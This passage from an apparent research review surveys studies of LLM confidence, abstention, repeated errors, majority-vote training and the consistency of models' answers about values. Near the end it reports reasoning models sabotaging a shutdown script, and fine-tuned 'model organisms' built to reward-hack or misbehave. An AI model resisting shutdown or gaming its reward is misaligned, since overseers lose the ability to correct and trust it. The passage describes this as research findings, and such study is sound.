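In the first phase, models had to answer every question. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers took the probability of the chosen option as its confidence, after rescaling the probabilities with a temperature fitted on 1,000 other questions. The fitted temperature was 4.1, so the original probabilities must have been far too extreme.

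In the second phase, a fifth option let the model abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its confidence from the first phase was the best predictor of which ones. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search of Wikipedia found relevant text. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

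However, the model was not very good at choosing which questions to answer. Wrong answers fell from 363 to 134, but right answers also fell, from 637 to 300. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, only about 5 percentage points higher than when it had to answer everything.

In the third phase, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, because people outside OpenAI cannot access GPT-4o's. They averaged Gemma's activity over 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference could not just reflect whether its answers were right. They then added this difference to Gemma's activity or subtracted it on 500 other questions. The largest change was about 6% of the activity's usual size, far smaller than the changes in the experiments on names.

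| Change to Gemma's activity | Abstained | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest shift towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| Strongest shift towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

Without the intervention, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The intervention clearly affected abstention, but it may not have done so purely through confidence in the answer. The researchers had ranked questions by the difference in probability between the best answer and the fifth option, abstention, so the activity they added may also have included a tendency to pick that option whatever the question.

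They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to answering, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. The large swing in the table is better evidence than the 67% figure. Under greedy decoding, the model abstains exactly when the fifth option is the most probable, so a shift of probability away from that option is nearly the same thing as a fall in abstention.

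In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. Leaving aside a small correction for difficulty, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch where the two are equal. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o switched at a threshold of about 46%, so it often abstained when the instruction called for an answer. It did use its confidence, but with a strong bias towards caution.

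The multiplier on confidence varied between models, at 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and 0.66 for Gemma. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. They excluded Llama 3.1 70B, which had abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. The results therefore show how confidence guides abstention in models that do abstain, and whether they do depends on the model and the prompt.

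### How models produce stated confidence

A user can get a model's stated confidence without access to its internals by asking for a percentage, a decimal between 0 and 1, or a phrase from a fixed list. In both studies led by Kumaran, the model received the question and its own earlier answer, then chose one of ten phrases ranging from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%).

A model might work out its confidence rating only when someone asks for it, or while it produces the answer. To find out which, Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's activity at individual tokens. Changes at the line break right after the answer raised or lowered the stated confidence, even though the request for a rating came later. The activity there could not depend on the request, because a model processes each token using only the text before it.

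The researchers also copied the activity at the line break from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying from another high-confidence answer had much less effect. Preventing the final token of the prompt from drawing directly on the question and answer hardly changed the rating. The model therefore seems to assess an answer as it finishes writing it, store the result, and retrieve it when asked for a rating.

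That assessment draws on more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38%. Stated confidence was nevertheless slightly worse than the average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones on these trivia questions (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

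### How far stated confidence departs from accuracy

Gemma 3 27B's ratings on trivia were reasonably well calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 12 percentage points. The gap can be much larger for smaller models on harder questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five small open models on MMLU-Pro, which consists of exam questions with ten options. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, for two measures of confidence.

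| Model | Right answers | Gap for token probability | Gap for stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.7% | 50 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.9% | 32 | 67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 19 | 61 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | 9 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 13 | 71 |

Because the models were overconfident, these figures imply that their average stated confidence was between about 85% and 98%, although each was right less than a third of the time. Llama's token probabilities were the best calibrated of the five, but its stated confidence was still 63 points too high.

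The gap depends heavily on the task. On four easier question sets, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as token probability, and sometimes better. A model that nearly always states high confidence will look well calibrated on questions it usually gets right, so good calibration on easy questions is weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar ones.

Changing the scale made less difference. When the researchers asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, all five models remained overconfident on MMLU-Pro, and the results for four of them shifted by less than 10 points. But the wording of the task could determine whether a model gave a usable rating. With one paraphrase, Mistral 7B gave a readable number for only 0.2% of the items in a set of film-review sentences. Leaving out replies without a readable number can make a model's stated confidence look more reliable than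 it is.

The gap for token probability also depends on how researchers compute it. In the same study, normalising the probabilities differently changed the gap by about 15 points on average. Small differences between published calibration figures may therefore reflect the method as much as the models.

The difference between the two measures persists in newer models. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, studied seven open models, including Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. In their preliminary experiments, token-based confidence was consistently better calibrated than stated confidence. Their main tests were multiple-choice, which favours token probability because the answer cannot be reworded.

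Stated confidence can also be uninformative even when internal activity is informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which probes had AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. When Ferrando and colleagues asked their smaller model whether it was sure it knew a name, it tended to answer "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening or weakening its internal familiarity signal shifted this answer only slightly.

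### Correcting stated confidence

The overconfidence may arise because developers don't usually train models to state how likely they are to be right. *ConfTuner* (2025) describes a way to do this using the Brier score, as Damani and colleagues also did in their training. It applies a version of the score to the probabilities the model gives to all the possible ratings, rather than only to the rating the model writes.

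In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the parts of the network that raise the model's confidence rating. They had Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B answer factual questions and then rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, they replaced it with the right one, as if the model had written it, and measured again how much more likely the model was to give a high rating than a low one. In some cases this difference fell sharply, so the model showed more confidence in its wrong answer than in the right one.

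The researchers used these cases to trace the overconfidence to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. In each model, mostly the same components ranked highest on three sets of questions. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, adjusting ten of these components while Qwen gave its rating reduced the average gap from 49 to 11 percentage points. For Llama, replacing their activity with an average reduced the gap from 57 points to 2.

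A small gap does not by itself make the ratings useful, since a model that is right 20% of the time could close it by rating every answer at 20%. Something like this may explain part of Llama's improvement. A milder adjustment left a larger gap of 6 points but gave a better Brier score (0.146 versus 0.161; lower is better).

### Why the measures can disagree

Suppose a user asks for the birthday of a researcher whose name the model recognises but whose birthday it never learned, and the model answers "15 June". The measures might then look like this (the values are invented):

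| Measure | What it describes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | This exact wording of the answer | 1% |
| Sampled agreement | How many of ten answers mean 15 June | 10% |
| Known-name feature | Whether the name is familiar | Active |
| Stated confidence | The model's rating of its finished answer | 85% |

These values are compatible because they measure different things. A name can be familiar to the model even when the birthday is not. The model gives the rating after it has produced a date, and the rating can depend on how well that date seems to fit the question. Any ordinary date fits a question about a birthday, which may be one reason a guess gets a high rating.

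Ambiguity can also affect confidence. Nikas and colleagues found patterns of activity that differed between ambiguous sentences and clearer rewrites. A model normally called a question about the current Dalai Lama's birth year clear, but it called the question slightly ambiguous when they added one of these patterns as it answered, even though its knowledge of the date had not changed.

The abstention experiments provide the best evidence that the measures partly diverge within one model. In all four models, stated confidence and token-based confidence were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. Each helped predict abstention after controlling for the other, although stated confidence predicted correctness less well. A model may therefore decline to answer a question even when it gives one option a high probability, because it separately rates its confidence in that answer as low.

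Both measures seem to capture only part of the model's internal activity. Kumaran and colleagues found that a probe of Gemma's activity just before it answered explained 58% of the variation in token-based confidence and 39% in stated confidence. Adding either measure to the activity did little to improve predictions of the other. But the same activity predicted whether Gemma's answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for token-based confidence.

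## Wrong answers that a model repeats consistently

Repeated sampling can expose an error only if the answers vary. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted the errors that this method misses. For each question that a model got wrong under greedy decoding, they sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. On SciQ, a set of science questions, they compared nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

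The low temperature inflates the count of matching samples. Suppose an answer has a probability of 90% at temperature 1 and there is only one alternative. At temperature 0.5, its probability would be about 99%, and all 15 samples would match it 83% of the time instead of 21%.

High agreement can also mislead at temperature 1. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so high agreement hardly lowered the chance of error. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini's samples agreed less often, and its answers were slightly more accurate. With step-by-step reasoning, 28% of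 GPT-4.1-mini's high-agreement answers were wrong.

Some of this agreement was on an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's for 35%. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, regardless of its content. Some questions may also have the wrong answer marked as correct, which would make the models look worse than they are.

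### Certain errors on known facts

A model may repeat an error because it learned something false. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) excluded such cases in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* by looking only at facts that a model could state correctly. They showed the model three solved examples and a question, then collected one greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.5. They counted the model as knowing the fact if all six answers exactly matched the correct one.

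The researchers then asked the question again with a short introduction before it. In one version, a child wants help with a school project. In another, which contains spelling mistakes, Bob, the weaker of two students, only needs to pass a hard test. When the greedy answer was now wrong, they measured the model's certainty by the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the errors on known facts were on the certain side of the threshold.

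One objection to the story about Bob is that a model might give a wrong answer because a weak student would, making the error a plausible continuation of the text. The same group's larger study, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), added instructions to be accurate and prompts that resemble ordinary requests. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B gave a wrong answer to questions they had answered correctly six times out of six. Each range covers the three models.

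| Prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Instruction to be accurate | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Speaker with a marked personality | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Story about Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |

Role-play therefore explains only a small part of the effect. For example, Llama 3.1 8B said in the knowledge test that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

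Across models and measures of certainty, 9% to 43% of the errors under ordinary requests were made with certainty. Multiplying this share by the error rate suggests that certain errors affected at most about 5% of the questions the models had passed. That is a small share, but a user who sees only the confident wrong answer cannot tell that a different prompt would have produced the right one.

Passing six times out of six is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it sounds. If the right answer has a probability of 75% at temperature 1 and there is only one alternative, its probability rises to 90% at temperature 0.5, so five samples will all be right 59% of the time. The later prompts also contained one solved example instead of three, which may account for some of the changed answers.

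Other evidence does support the distinction between known and unknown facts. Simhi and colleagues computed the average difference in models' internal activity between right and wrong answers, then added it to that activity as the models answered. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts, compared with 5% to 7% of the errors on facts the models had not stated in any of six attempts. The intervention adds no facts, so it should help mainly when the model already stores the fact.

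The high-certainty errors also recurred across prompts more often than chance would explain. On Natural Questions, the sets of these errors under two different prompts overlapped by 13% to 41%, while random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 4% to 14%. (The overlap is the number of errors in both sets divided by the number in either.) Post-training seemed to make the model more confident in its errors. About a fifth of the Mistral base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the post-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

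### Errors that survive rewording

All the errors in these two studies are recoverable, because the model gives the right answer to a plainer prompt. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested how many errors are recoverable in general. They put questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, without any documents. When a model got the original question wrong, they varied it in three respects:

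- They wrote up to 30 paraphrases that added no hints.
- They used three instructions, each asking for only the answer.
- They used greedy decoding and four combinations of temperature and top-p.

An error was recoverable if any of these conditions produced the right answer. It was persistent if none did and the model never expressed doubt. A third category held the questions that the model never got right but on which it expressed doubt at least once. The researchers then repeated the classification with a fourth instruction, which told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. With ten paraphrases, the errors divided as follows:

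| Instructions | Recoverable | Persistent | Never right, some doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Answer only, plus one inviting "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Most persistent errors seem to depend on the model not being invited to express doubt. But a question left the persistent category if the model answered "I don't know" even once, under any condition, so the fall from 36% to 4% doesn't show that the models would reliably abstain on those questions.

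Kim and colleagues call persistent errors "confabulations", but Farquhar and colleagues had earlier used that word for arbitrary answers that change from sample to sample. If a model sometimes names the right target for sotorasib and sometimes the wrong one, Farquhar and colleagues would call it a confabulation, while Kim and colleagues would call it a "semantic illusion", their term for a recoverable error, because one of the attempts is right.

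Persistent errors can also differ from one attempt to the next, because the label requires only that the right answer never appears. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, all wrong and stated without doubt. On those three attempts alone, the errors would count as persistent, yet semantic entropy would easily flag them because they differ.

"Recoverable" has a similar weakness, since a model can be right by luck. If it has a 10% chance of guessing correctly on each attempt, ten independent attempts will include at least one right answer

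1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

of the time, and thirty attempts will do so 96% of the time. Luck matters most when there are few plausible answers. For a birthday, ten random guesses would include the right date only about 3% of the time.

Luck could explain many of the correct answers. For half of the recoverable questions, at most 17% of the 30 paraphrases (about five) produced the right answer on Gemma, and at most 13% (about four) did on Llama. Kim and colleagues found that the paraphrases did not make the correct answer more probable on average, which is evidence against accidental hints, but a model that is guessing will sometimes be right without a hint. A recoverable question could also be misclassified as persistent, because a model with a 13% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would fail all ten attempts about 25% of the time.

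The share of attempts that are right would be more informative than whether the model is ever right. If the model is right in 17% of attempts, the right answer could still be its most common one, provided the wrong answers vary. The same 17% would mean much less if the other 83% of attempts all gave the same wrong answer.

### Matching the detector to the error

When the instructions asked only for the answer, seven detectors that rely on some measure of uncertainty missed 34% of the persistent errors and 36% of the recoverable ones. When the instructions invited doubt, the detectors missed 50% of the remaining persistent errors and still 36% of the recoverable ones. The detectors saw only the original question in both cases, so their miss rate for persistent errors rose because the invitation had removed most of the ones that were easier to detect. The 50% is a rough figure because the standard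 deviation across the seven methods was 34 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues also compared the sources of these signals. Expressions of doubt in the text worked best for questions where the model had shown doubt, and worst for persistent errors. Internal activity detected persistent errors best. Methods that compare samples were best at correcting recoverable errors, presumably because the right answer is often among the samples. Each group contained only two to four methods, and some methods belonged to more than one group, so the ranking may partly reflect the particular methods tested.

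Uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors but only 4% of the persistent ones. Only methods that used outside information corrected a substantial share of the persistent errors, about 20%. Rewording a question is therefore an easy first step, and a search is worthwhile if rewording fails.

Tan and colleagues made a similar comparison for self-consistent errors. The table shows the range of AUROCs across four models and two question sets. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to chance.

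| Method | Self-consistent errors | Errors that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on right and wrong answers | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy can't score far above 0.5 here, almost by definition, because if every error in the test has an entropy near zero, no right answer can have a much lower one. Token probability does little better on self-consistent errors, while the probe loses some accuracy but remains useful. The probe's scores fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 when the researchers trained it on one set of questions and tested it on the other.

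Simhi and colleagues found a similar result for high-certainty errors on known facts. Filters based on certainty worked well on errors overall but poorly on these, and prompts that asked the model to reflect did even worse. A probe did better, especially when high-certainty errors made up most of the wrong answers in its training data.

### Errors that compound within an answer

In a long answer, a guess becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the rest. Suppose a model writing a biography gives Leeds as the birthplace, though it had no more reason to choose Leeds than Oslo or Madrid. If it then names a school, it is likely to choose one in Leeds. Samples that continue from that point may agree on Leeds, although samples started from the beginning would not.

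Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied this by comparing a model with a stronger one, which serves as the reference. For each possible next token x, the disagreement between them is

δ(x) = ln P(x) − ln R(x)

where P is the model's probability and R is the reference's. Averaging over the tokens the model might draw gives

average of δ² = bias² + risk

Bias is the average of δ, and risk is its variance. The bias can be split again:

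bias = reference surprise − entropy

Reference surprise is the average of −ln R(x), and entropy measures the spread of the model's own next-token probabilities. Of these quantities, a detector can compute only entropy from the model alone.

Suppose a model gives one token 90% and another 10%, and the reference gives them 99% and 1%. Then δ is −0.10 for the first token and 2.30 for the second. The bias is 0.14, so bias² is 0.02, while the risk is 0.52. Almost all of the disagreement comes from the one draw in ten that selects the second token, which has a probability of only 1% under the reference. If the reference had also given 90% and 10%, both bias and risk would be zero. The model's entropy would be 0.33 nats in either case, so entropy can't distinguish a harmless choice from a dangerous one.

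In long answers by Qwen3 models, bias, entropy and risk all rose at the first unsupported claim. Entropy fell halfway back within one token, while bias and risk took three to five. Semantic entropy showed a similar pattern across whole claims. In four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, it was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. There were 10,900 of these later claims and 2,858 first ones, so semantic entropy was a weaker detector for most of the errors.

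False claims also tended to follow other false claims. In answers that mixed true and false claims, the smallest model was 1.08 times as likely to make a false claim after a false one as after a true one, and the 8-billion-parameter model was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model was still less likely to make a false claim in either case. After a true claim, its chance of making a false one was 29%, compared with 74% for the smallest model. The ratios imply that after a false claim, the chance was about 50%, compared with about 80%.

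The paper's headline claim that bigger models are less reliable needs the same qualification, because it concerns relative decline within an answer. On one set of prompts, the false share of Qwen3 32B's claims rose by 153% over the course of an answer, from 11% to about 28%. The 0.6-billion-parameter model's false share rose by 14%, but from a much higher starting point, going from 63% to about 72%.

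Some runs of false claims may occur because the topic is hard or the details are obscure, which would affect both the first claim and the later ones. Chakrabarti therefore intervened when the disagreement at a token was large, lowering the probability of tokens with unusual values of δ to reduce the risk while keeping the bias the same. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models from three families.

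This is good evidence that the choice of tokens affects what follows. It is weaker evidence that the models already had the knowledge to do better, because the intervention used the stronger model's probabilities at every step and so may have added some of its knowledge. For the same reason, the method shows what an ideal correction could achieve but is not yet practical. Risk also measures disagreement with the reference rather than falsehood, so it is zero when both models make the same mistake with the same probability. The labels for true and false claims came from a Claude model with web search and could contain errors.

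### Training on a model's own majority answer

Training can create uniform errors as well as pass on existing ones. In test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model trains on questions without known answers. It answers each question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and training rewards the samples that match it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the method lets models improve without human labels.

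The gains are possible because, as in ordinary majority voting, the right answer can win with fewer than half of the samples. If it leads with 30% of them and each round of training doubles the odds of the winning answer, its probability will reach 87% after four rounds.

The same process does harm when the most common answer is wrong. If one wrong answer has 40%, the right one 30% and a third answer 30%, four rounds would raise the leading answer to 91% and cut the right one to 4%. The model becomes more consistent in both examples, and the vote doesn't show whether the leading answer is right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop: each round makes the false majority larger and the next label more confidently wrong. It also found that false majorities become much more common as questions get harder.

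*From the Inside Out* (2026) compared majority labels with true answers by training Qwen2.5 7B on AIME problems from 2024. Agreement among the samples rose much faster with majority labels, but the extra agreement did not bring higher accuracy. A model trained on majority labels can earn the reward by answering consistently, so agreement among its samples becomes a worse measure of confidence as training proceeds.

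A wrong label does less damage when the model's answers are scattered, because samples with a different wrong answer still correctly get a reward of zero. *TRUER* (2026) describes this effect, known in the field as the "lucky hit". For example, if 20% of samples give the label's wrong answer, 10% give the right answer and 70% give other wrong answers, then 70% of the rewards are correct. But the only samples that earn a positive reward are wrong, so a high share of correct rewards does not guarantee that training moves the model towards the right answer.

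The proposed remedies try to find out when the majority deserves trust:

- One method gives positive rewards only when the consensus is strong. This excludes scattered guesses but lets through a wrong answer that the model already repeats.
- Another rewords the question and favours answers that have support under both versions, which would not help with a persistent error that is the same each time.
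- Some methods train a verifier on the model's own consensus. As *TRUER* points out, a false consensus can then mislead the verifier too.
- *Tool Verification* gives more weight in the vote to answers that pass an external check.

*TRUER* uses a separate component to correct the rewards, and freezes it before the model starts training on the new questions. The external check and the frozen component have an advantage over the other remedies because growing agreement among the model's answers can't change them. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable.

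### Errors that different models share

Asking a second model is a useful check on an answer that the first one repeats if the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice tests. If they chose randomly among three wrong options, they would match one time in three. Matches were more common between models from the same developer, with the same architecture or of similar size. They were also more common between accurate models, so models' errors may not become more independent as the models become more accurate.

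Ding found signs that models from different companies also share wrong answers. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 missed the same 15 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. About five matches would be expected from the options each model tends to choose when wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched on 10 of 14 shared errors, again with about five expected. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched on 6 of 12, which could be chance. These samples are small, and the answer key might be wrong on one question, where all four models gave the same answer.

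Models' errors are even more strongly correlated in forecasting. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. Some of this correlation may not come from shared misconceptions. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, three models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

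Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much such correlations matter. They had 15 open models judge whether fixed claims were true. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, two independent models would both accept 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 would raise this to 2.5%, and the maximum is 5%, when the better model makes no error that the other doesn't share.

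Choosing models from different families did little to reduce the share of false claims that both models accepted. With one kind of probe for reading the models' judgements, the share fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, although the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With another kind of probe, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the two models mattered as much as their differences. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models accepted in their written answers were false.

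Checking for contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" can't both be true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models accept both claims, they share an error. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are as consistent as correct ones, so this check misses the error.

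Models' repeated errors overlap much less on open questions. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. In *HACK*, errors on facts that both models knew overlapped by only 9% to 16%. These results are compatible with the others because an open question allows many more wrong answers than a test with four options. Llama 3.1 70B is also much larger than Qwen2.5 14B, so it should know more. A second model is therefore more useful when it answers an open question independently than when it picks from a short list or judges a claim.

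Tan and colleagues used this to improve detection. They gave a model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's internal activity, and combined this probe with the first model's probe. On self-consistent errors, the AUROC rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Much of the improvement may come from the second model's greater knowledge. For Qwen2.5 7B's answers to science questions, adding a second model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC from 0.83 to at most 0.85, while adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.88. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best combination used only the second model's activity.

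## Contradictory samples about values, actions and identity

Many questions about what a model values, what it would do or what it is have no reference answer that would expose a repeated error, as the correct date would for a birthday. Agreement between the model's answers is therefore one of the few things a researcher can check. But disagreement is hard to interpret, because an agent with stable views can still answer the same question in different ways.

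One reason samples contradict each other is that instructions, like factual questions, can be ambiguous. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which reasoning models were told to work through a series of problems and also to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Other researchers later found that this largely stopped once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. Different samples had apparently resolved the conflicting instructions differently.

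Another reason is indifference. If a model has no preference but must name one option, small cues in the prompt may decide its choice.

### Forced choices between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to say which they preferred by replying with only "A" or "B". For most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times at temperature 1 and also swapped the order of the options. They then assumed that a model gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much it favours that outcome, which varies randomly around an average. The chance of choosing outcome 1 over outcome 2 is then

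P = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² is its variance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. Equal averages give 50%.

To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives saved. They then worked out how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, roughly ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life.

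An exchange rate of this kind doesn't show how strong the preference is. If a is the same for both countries, the rate is the exponential of the gap in b divided by a, so a gap of 2.3 with a at 1 gives the same rate of 10 as a gap of 0.23 with a at 0.1. If every utility has a variance of 1, a model with the larger gap would save one Japanese person rather than one American 95% of the time, compared with 56% for a model with the smaller gap. The second model would be nearly indifferent to both the country and the number of lives.

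Mazeika and colleagues looked for indifference by asking GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car. It answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o expresses indifference by always picking "A" when it has to choose. They therefore average over both orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split. This made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices not used in the fitting. If the researchers had sampled only one order, the agreement among GPT-4o's answers would have looked like a firm preference for whichever option they listed first.

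Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the lack of a neutral option had created the preferences between countries. They asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between every pair of 11 countries, in both orders. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison.

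Khan and colleagues take this as evidence that the format had largely produced the preferences. But a model could also choose "No preference" because its training taught it to call all lives equal, even if its other choices imply otherwise. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o might deny such a preference if asked outright, and offering a neutral option is close to asking outright. Indifference between countries also can't explain the exchange rate by itself. A rate of ten to one implies saving one Japanese person over nine Americans, whereas an agent that cared only about the number of lives would save the nine Americans. Indifference could explain the rate only if GPT-4o's forced choices also depended little on the numbers. The results with the neutral option therefore cast doubt on a strong preference between nationalities but don't rule one out.

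Other changes of format also affect models' answers. Khan and colleagues put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five leading models, reversing the order of the response options or asking for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation of countries' average answers. In a simulated hiring task, asking for reasons before a rating also changed which cover letters some models favoured. The survey tests used a temperature of zero, so repeating one version of a question would have revealed almost none of this variation.

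### Grouping answers by position

Graham and colleagues tried to remove both ambiguity and indifference. They wrote 175 short questions that should have only one reasonable reading and that either involve high stakes or have a clearly desirable answer. One comes from someone who has had four beers and wants to hear that it is fine to drive home. Others ask what the model would do if it could copy itself onto servers outside its developers' control, what tools it has access to, and whether it has goals that its developers didn't intend. The replies are open-ended, so a model can say that a question is unclear or that it doesn't care. If it does this every time, it counts as having one position.

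The researchers asked each question 20 times. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read all 20 replies together and grouped them by position. Two replies are incompatible if no single agent could sincerely endorse both. The paper calls such contradictions "incoherence", though the term here covers only repeated answers to the same question.

This grouping is looser than the one in semantic entropy, which requires each answer to entail the other. "1998" and "1 October 1998" are compatible, so they would count as one position here but as two meanings under semantic entropy. However, a vague reply such as "it depends" may be compatible with two replies that contradict each other, so the judge has to decide which group to put it in.

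The score is the entropy of the groups in nats. Raising e to this score gives the effective number of positions, the number of equally common positions that would have the same entropy.

| Split of 20 replies | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of positions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 19, 1 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| 10, 10 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1.61 | 5 |

Sixteen chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5, averaged 0.06 nats of entropy. A model would get that score if one of its 20 replies contradicted the rest on 30% of the questions and all 20 agreed on the others. All 20 replies took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

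### Fine-tuned models with several identities

A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned to write insecure code averaged 0.89 nats, or about 2.4 effective positions per question. It is one of several "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave so they can study the misbehavior. Earlier work found that training a model only to write insecure code, without mentioning the flaws, also made it misbehave on many unrelated subjects.

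Graham and colleagues tested this model and several others built on GPT-4.1:

- "Reward hacks" had learned from examples that exploit a stated measure of success instead of doing the task.
- "Wolf" had learned from harmless-looking personal details that together match the biography of Adolf Hitler.
- "Scatological" had learned to bring up defecation.
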